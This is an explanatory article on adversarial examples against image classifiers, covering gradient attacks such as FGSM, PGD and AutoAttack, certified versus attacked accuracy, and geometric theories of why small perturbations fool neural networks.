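# Adversarial examples and the verification of neural networks

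## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and a change too faint for a person to see turns the network's correct label into a clearly wrong one. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the change is a deliberate worst case and that the network gives its wrong answer with high confidence. Whether a network's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right is a separate question, called calibration. Some researchers look for adversarial changes, some train networks to resist them, and others write verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no harmful change exists within the limit for a given network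 and input.

### Classifiers, weights and gradients

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which take an input and return one label from a fixed set. The input is a list of numbers. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

A neural network computes its label in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer has one score for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

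Training sets a network's weights using a loss function, which turns the scores into a single number that is low when the correct class is well ahead and high when it trails. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against the gradient, many thousands of times. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input. This gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, so it shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, uses this gradient to change the image in a single step.

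The margin, on which much of what follows depends, is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network's answer is right when the margin is positive, and an attack tries to push the margin below zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable robustness, describes verification as finding the smallest margin over all the changes an attacker may make. If that minimum is above zero, the network is robust at that input.

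### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation set contains every changed input an attacker may use, usually all points within some radius ε of the original. The two most common distance measures are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single input value, and ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. For an input with only two values, the ℓ∞ set is a square and the ℓ2 set is a disc, both centred on the original point.

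The radius is a proxy for human judgement about whether two inputs deserve the same label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes that judgement in its definition of an adversarial example, which is a changed input that a person labels the same as the original but the network labels differently. Nobody can ask a person about every point in a ball, so researchers pick a radius small enough that the true label should hold throughout it. This is convenient but rather crude, because rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its subject unchanged but can move it far outside any small ball, where a result about the ball does not cover it.

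Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or trains a substitute network and attacks that. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that "black-box" rarely means complete ignorance, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures showed. Most work on provable robustness assumes a white-box attacker, because a guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against those who know less.

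A network small enough to work by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two input values, x1 and x2, and two ReLU units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = c − h1 − 2·h2

Here c is a constant. The input is (0, 1), and the attacker may change each value by up to 3 (an ℓ∞ radius of 3), so x1 ranges from −3 to 3 and x2 from −2 to 4. At the original input, h1 = ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the margin is c − 1 and the network classifies the input correctly when c > 1. It is harder to find how large c must be for the margin to stay positive over the whole square, because the square contains infinitely many points.

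### The discovery

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a spam email could get past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, with a few word changes that left the message readable. For some years afterwards, many researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

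Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017), undercut that hope. Their attack uses the gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score and pulls the input back if it goes beyond a maximum distance from the original. They tested it on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot easily remove them, so the attack could only raise the counts. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Attackers without access to the detector did only slightly worse by training a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks at first looked much tougher because their score is nearly flat over large regions, which left the attack with almost no slope to follow. The attack evaded them too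 once the researchers added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the same phenomenon, which they had found while pursuing a different aim, and named it "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to another class, and expected to see the background or the object itself alter. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example very close to the original. In one set of pictures, the network classified all the changed images as "ostrich".

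They also found that the examples carry over between networks. They split the training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and attacked the first. When they enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), the second network got 43% of the altered digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At the original size, about 0.06, the effect was weak, with 5.9% errors compared with 2.4% for noise.

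Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake, which measures how sensitive a network is. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a limit on the size of the change and did as much damage as they could within it. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, and most later measurements of robustness also fix the limit first.

### Why noise tests do not settle the worst case

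Sensor noise, fog, motion blur and poor focus also change a network's input, but nobody selects them to exploit its weights. The source of the data can change too, and a network trained on one hospital's scans may be given scans from a machine with different contrast. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the average accuracy when corruptions occur at roughly their real-world frequency, and adversarial robustness as the minimum accuracy over all small changes. Its benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two well-known image networks, the error on unchanged images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the loss of accuracy due to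 corruption hardly shrank.

A network can perform well on average under random noise and still fail under much smaller changes chosen to fool it. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

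Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain the gap with geometry. Suppose the nearest point at which the label changes lies at distance r from the input. An attacker can move straight towards that point. Random noise in a space of d dimensions is usually almost at right angles to that direction, and only about 1/√d of its length lies along it. The noise therefore has to be roughly √d times r in length before the label changes. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability, and extended it to curved boundaries with small curvature. Their measurements on deep networks agreed. The factor √d is 28 for a 784-pixel digit and nearly 390 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, so an input can be very close to a boundary and still pass almost any noise test.

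An attacker also needs little control to narrow the gap. If the attacker can search only a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor drops to 10, and a change of that size may still be too small to notice in a detailed image.

Testing a network on more random noise does little to rule out adversarial examples. If the network correctly labels a thousand noisy copies of an image, we can be fairly confident that noise of that kind fools it less than about 0.3% of the time. But an attacker needs only one failure and can search for it deliberately.

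*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that greater robustness to adversarial changes does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions either, and argues that the corruptions matter more in many applications. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made predictions noticeably steadier under ordinary disturbances. A proof that covers a whole perturbation set covers any noise within that set, whatever the cause, but heavy fog or blur usually falls outside it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes vision models as still losing performance under both engineered attacks and common corruptions.

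### Three accuracies

The simplest measure of a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test inputs it labels correctly. Its true robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly at every point of the perturbation set. That second number is the one everybody wants. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers close in on it from two sides:

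certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still gets right when researchers run a named attack on each one. Every failure found this way is real, but the attack may miss others, so the measured share can be too high but not too low. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network gets right and for which someone has proved that no change in the set alters the answer. A proof method may fail on an input that is in fact robust, so certified accuracy can be too low, but it can't be too high if the proofs are sound.

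In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both proofs and attacks to measure one network's robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They built the network so that its scores can change only slowly with the input, which makes proofs require little computation, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Its clean accuracy was 81.1%.

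| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Neither proved nor broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

Even the largest of these radii, spread evenly over the image, amounts to only about two brightness levels out of 255 per value. Yet at that radius the true figure could be anywhere between 40.4% and 62.6%, because for more than a fifth of the test images nobody knows whether a harmful change exists.

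The upper figure depends heavily on the attack, because a weak attack produces a high attacked accuracy whether or not the network is robust. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDFs with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinearity was protecting it. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and when they later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues on nonlinear detectors, they found that those detectors were vulnerable.

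For the inequality to hold, both figures must refer to the same network, test inputs and perturbation set. Some certificates are statistical and have a small stated chance of being wrong, say 0.1%, so the lower bound is not certain. Extending the result from a test set to future inputs requires a further assumption. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius, but only if inputs from different classes are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Where the sets do overlap, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on all of those inputs.

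*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which tests image classifiers on seven medical datasets, follows good practice by reporting separate results for clean images, for five common corruptions and for two gradient attacks. But it averages each attack's results over four radii from 1/255 to 8/255, so a model that stays accurate at 1/255 and fails at 8/255 can have the same average as one whose accuracy declines slowly. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the radius instead.

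## Experiments with gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They differ in how many steps they take, where they start and which quantity they maximize or minimize. These choices can greatly affect the measured accuracy. One network had an accuracy of 89% under one attack and zero under another with the same radius.

### One step

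Write L(x) for the loss at an input x, and g for its gradient there. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + … + gn·δn

This first-order expansion treats the loss near x as a constant slope. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δi can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. A term gi·δi is largest when δi has the same sign as gi and is as big as the limit allows. The best change is therefore

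x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the sizes |gi|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced.

For a linear model, changing each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the loss as much as possible within that limit. Logistic regression with two classes adds up the weighted inputs into one score, and for a given correct label the loss depends only on that score, so the signs of the gradient are the same for every input with that label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

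The effect of an attack depends heavily on the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose a linear score gives each value a weight of size 0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, about 0.031. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by only about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. For d inputs, the factor is √d. If the weights vary in size but their average size is still 0.01, the worst-case change still lowers the score by about 0.96, and a random change typically moves it a little more than before.

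The first results, from 2014, are mainly of historical interest, since nobody had trained these networks to resist attack. Changing a photograph of a panda by ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label GoogLeNet gave it. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, ε = 0.25 gave a shallow softmax classifier (logistic regression for more than two classes) an error rate of 99.9%. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. On CIFAR-10, a similar network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1.

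Some of these radii were large. A change of 0.25 moves a pixel a quarter of the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. The CIFAR-10 radius applies to rescaled images, so it is not directly comparable with the 8/255 of later work. Goodfellow and colleagues also took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks fail because they behave too much like linear models, a theory that later experiments tested.

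### Many small steps

FGSM uses the slope at the original image for the whole distance ε, although the slope may change along the way. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that FGSM caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for radii from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, so a much larger radius helped the attacker little.

Iterated FGSM takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. After each step, the attacker clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. The method comes from Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being photographed with a phone. They moved each value by one brightness level per step.

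They also tried lowering the loss for the label that the network considers least likely, instead of raising the loss for the correct label. On a normally trained network at a radius of 16 levels, 20 steps away from the correct label reduced accuracy to 25.9%, while 20 steps towards the least likely label reduced it to 0.7%. So extra steps alone did not make the attack strong, and the choice of objective mattered more.

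Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the iterated attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(g) )

where g is now the gradient at x(t), α is the step size and Π moves a point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit, Π is the same clipping as before. For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Π pulls the point back to the surface of the ball. PGD usually starts from a random point in the set, and the attacker can restart it many times and keep the worst result.

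Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 levels, using two normally trained networks of different widths. FGSM reduced accuracy to 27.5% on the narrower network and 32.7% on the wider one, while PGD reduced it to 0.8% and 3.5%. Testing the narrower network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 26 percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues also checked how much the starting point matters. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and recorded the final loss. The end points were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with a much higher loss than PGD does, but added that isolated points of this kind might still exist. The conjecture helped make PGD the standard test, but in later experiments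 other gradient attacks beat it on many networks.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the radius and look for a mistake inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong label t, as Szegedy and colleagues had done earlier. The requirement "the label must be t" has no useful gradient, because a label either changes or stays the same. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function of the scores:

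f(x′) = max( highest score among the other classes − score of t, 0 )

This is zero once t has the highest score and positive before that. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change and λ sets how much the wrong label is worth compared with a small change. If λ is too small, the search stays near the original image and fails. If it is too large, the search rushes towards the wrong label and ends up with a bigger change than it needed.

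The attack runs gradient descent for one value of λ, then raises λ if the search failed and lowers it if it succeeded. Carlini and Wagner did this 20 times per image when they compared versions of f, with 10,000 descent steps each time. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. They started from several random points near the original image and kept the successful result closest to it. Because image files store only whole brightness levels, they then rounded every pixel and adjusted single pixels where rounding had undone the attack.

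Among seven candidates for f, the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. Near the original image, the network gives the wrong label almost no probability, so the slope is about a millionth. The slope is about a half by the time the search reaches an adversarial example, and no single λ suits both points. The raw scores, by contrast, change almost linearly between the two points.

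On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack succeeded every time against an undefended network, with an average change of 0.006. Iterated FGSM succeeded 99% of the time with an average change of 0.01, and FGSM succeeded only 2% of the time. When any wrong label would do, all three succeeded on every image with a change of about 0.004, or one brightness level. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%. Their attacks were usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

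### Attacks without the weights

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how often adversarial examples made on one handwritten-digit classifier also fool another. They split the training digits into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind, including logistic regression and neural networks, on each set. More than 94% of the adversarial examples made on one logistic regression model also fooled another. For neural networks, the figure was at least 49%.

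Transfer varied more between different kinds of model. Of the digits made to fool logistic regression, 91% also fooled a support vector machine and 87% a decision tree. The neural network was the hardest to fool by transfer, with error rates between 0.8% and 38%. The changes in these experiments were large, at 0.25 to 0.3 per pixel for the attacks that used FGSM. Transfer can be much weaker for small changes, as in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

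An attacker is more likely to succeed with a substitute model trained on the target's labels. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a logistic regression model on the returned labels, and attacked that model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that a substitute that imitates the target learns where its decision boundary lies, whereas an attacker who trains only on separate data relies partly on luck.

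A stronger white-box attack can produce examples that transfer less well. Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial examples made in many steps transferred to other networks less often than those made in one. The extra steps may fit the change too closely to the network used to produce it.

Query-only attacks need no substitute network. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one that uses only the scores the network returns. At each step, the attack picks a random square patch of the image, alters it while keeping the total change roughly at the limit, and queries the network. It keeps the new patch only if the result is worse for the correct class. On ImageNet, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the previous best method. It sometimes beat white-box attacks, which can happen when a network's gradients are close to zero or point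 in unhelpful directions.

### Combining attacks

By 2020 there were many published defences and no agreed way to test them. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) had warned that a defence may do well in a test only because the researchers implemented the attack weakly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two reasons why even a correctly implemented PGD attack can do badly.

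One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

Cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probability of the top class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein designed a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores doesn't change it.

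Their ensemble, AutoAttack, needs no tuning by the user. It runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two quite different attacks. These are the Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, and FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which searches for the smallest successful change. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

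Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks and found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in 48 cases. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight of those. In the remaining case, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original researchers had used 180 restarts. AutoAttack also found lower accuracy than reported for all nine randomised defences tested. For these, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs to smooth out the randomness.

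Four of the CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255, show that a single attack can miss many adversarial examples. The figures are each network's accuracy under each attack.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| B | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
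| C | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

On network B, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. On network C, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, the Square Attack was weaker than the other three attacks, which gave nearly the same results. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

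AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked set of attacks with an automatically selected one, but still used one fixed radius.

### The minimum-norm ensembles of July 2026

A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, returns the size of the smallest successful change it found for each image. From these sizes, researchers can calculate the network's accuracy under the attack at any radius. This accuracy is the share of test images that the network classified correctly before the attack and for which the smallest change found is larger than the radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built their ensembles on this idea in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

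They began with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD, and ran them with random restarts and different target labels. The smallest change that any attack found for each image was the strongest available estimate of the minimum, which they call the attack frontier. Running every attack takes a lot of computation, so a program builds an ensemble that needs less. It repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack moves the ensemble furthest toward the frontier per added query, and stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

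Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the number of those 13 networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes.

| Distance | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual radius | Average difference at that radius |
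|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points in favour of the ensemble |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points in favour of the ensemble |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points in favour of AutoAttack |

The comparison at a fixed radius is easier to interpret than the comparison of curves. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii and joined the points with straight lines. They also measured the curves against a frontier made from their own pool of attacks. At the usual ℓ∞ radius, which most papers report, AutoAttack was still slightly ahead after six years of work. The gains were larger under ℓ2, where the attacked accuracy of one ImageNet network fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack often needed fewer queries on weak networks, because it stops attacking an image once it has found an adversarial example. Under ℓ∞, it used between 192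 and 6,691 queries per image.

The curves also show how much a leaderboard's rankings depend on the radius it uses. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at different ℓ2 radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the small budget to reject weak candidates early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new one further. But a better attack could also lower the established network's curve, so the ranking holds only for the attacks used. The pool also contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give faithful results for defences that hide their gradients. The Square Attack helps AutoAttack with such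 defences.

### When an attack fails

The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to show how a gradient attack misses a mistake. Its margin is c − h1 − 2·h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). With c = 10, the margin at the original input (0, 1) is 9, and the attacker may again change each input value by up to 3.

Since x1 − x2 is −1, the second unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. The first unit grows with either input, so FGSM raises both as far as the bound allows and reaches (3, 4). There h1 = 7 and h2 is still 0, so the margin is 3 and the network still classifies the input correctly. But at (3, −2), another corner of the same square, h1 = 1 and h2 = 5, so the margin is 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 and the network misclassifies the input.

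PGD from the original point does no better. Each step adds the same amount to both inputs, so their difference stays at −1 and the second unit never turns on. The attack reaches (3, 4) and stays there, regardless of the step size or number of steps.

A random start can fix this. In the 35% of the square where x1 is greater than x2, the second unit is on, and every step raises x1 and lowers x2 until the attack reaches (3, −2). From another 42% of the square, PGD ends at (3, 4) again. In the remaining 24%, both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Ten independent random starts would all miss the mistake about 1.4% of the time. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a mistake, so the number of restarts needed can't be calculated.

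Random restarts strengthen attacks on real networks too. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps. When the attack also used 1,000 random restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on newer image models, including vision transformers.

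Restarts help less when the gradient is uninformative almost everywhere. When Mądry and colleagues tested one of their MNIST networks with ℓ2 changes, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a radius of 4.5. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another, so the network could hardly have been as robust as it looked. An attack that used the network's decisions instead of gradients showed that the network was much weaker.

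A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not show whether it is robust. PGD from the original point goes to (3, 4) and fails whether c is 10 or 12, even though the small network makes a mistake somewhere in the square when c is 10 and makes none when c is 12.

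## Theories of why small changes fool networks, and how they were tested

A theory of adversarial examples should explain why such small changes fool a network, and why changes made for one network often fool another. Researchers have looked for the cause in the near-linear arithmetic of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, and the way a network packs information into its layers. Several of these causes can operate at once, and much of the disagreement is about how much each contributes to the failures of real image classifiers.

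### Too much linearity

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. But an attack on one network often fools others, which would be unlikely if each network were irregular in its own way, and simple linear models are vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, so the effects of many tiny changes to the input add up. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because near-linear networks are easier to train, which gives deep networks the same weakness as linear models. Networks trained for the same task should also learn similar weights, which would explain why attacks transfer.

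Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of FGSM and also noted that RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, were less vulnerable.

However, a linear score is fragile only if its slope is steep, and the linearity theory does not explain why training produces weights that together make it steep. The loss also curves within the usual attack radius, which is why PGD finds mistakes that FGSM misses.

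### High-dimensional geometry

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The network had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

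They proved that any classifier with a small error rate μ on the inner sphere must have mistakes close to most points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. The arrangement that keeps mistakes farthest away on average is a single round cap, and even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

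The result does not depend on the type of network. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a network of squaring units, which can solve the task perfectly and did so when trained on unlimited data. When trained on one million points instead, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But 325 of the 500 numbers that determine the shape of its boundary were outside the range that a perfect solution requires, so adversarial examples existed.

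The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, so the method can group points by sphere using only the distances between them.

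Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to any classifier, as long as the classes are spread out enough. Suppose two classes each cover half of a 500-dimensional sphere evenly, and a classifier gives each label to half of the sphere. By their theorem, at least about 90% of points are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point given the other label, measured along the surface. They proved similar results for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but these become weak when a class is concentrated in a small part of the space, as classes of real images are.

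To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. They then compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, even after training on adversarial examples. They concluded that image complexity matters more than the number of pixels.

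Real networks are also much less robust than geometry alone would require. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes covering 1% of MNIST digits at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3. People are another counterexample, as *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out, since they seem to classify images accurately and robustly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere results are a warning about geometry and probably do not explain adversarial images by themselves.

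A different geometric theory assumes that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a network can classify points on this surface well but points just off it badly, and that an attacker can leave the surface in many directions. This may describe many attacks on images, but it cannot explain all adversarial examples, because the attacks of Gilmer and colleagues stayed on the spheres that contained their data.

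### Mistakes under random noise

Shifting the question from clean images to noisy ones makes the geometric theory easier to test. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier. If it mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value, the nearest mistake lies at an ℓ2 distance of

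−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, the distance from the original image to a flat boundary is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away. A network that fails on 1% of noisy copies should therefore have adversarial examples very close to the original, even if its boundary is flat.

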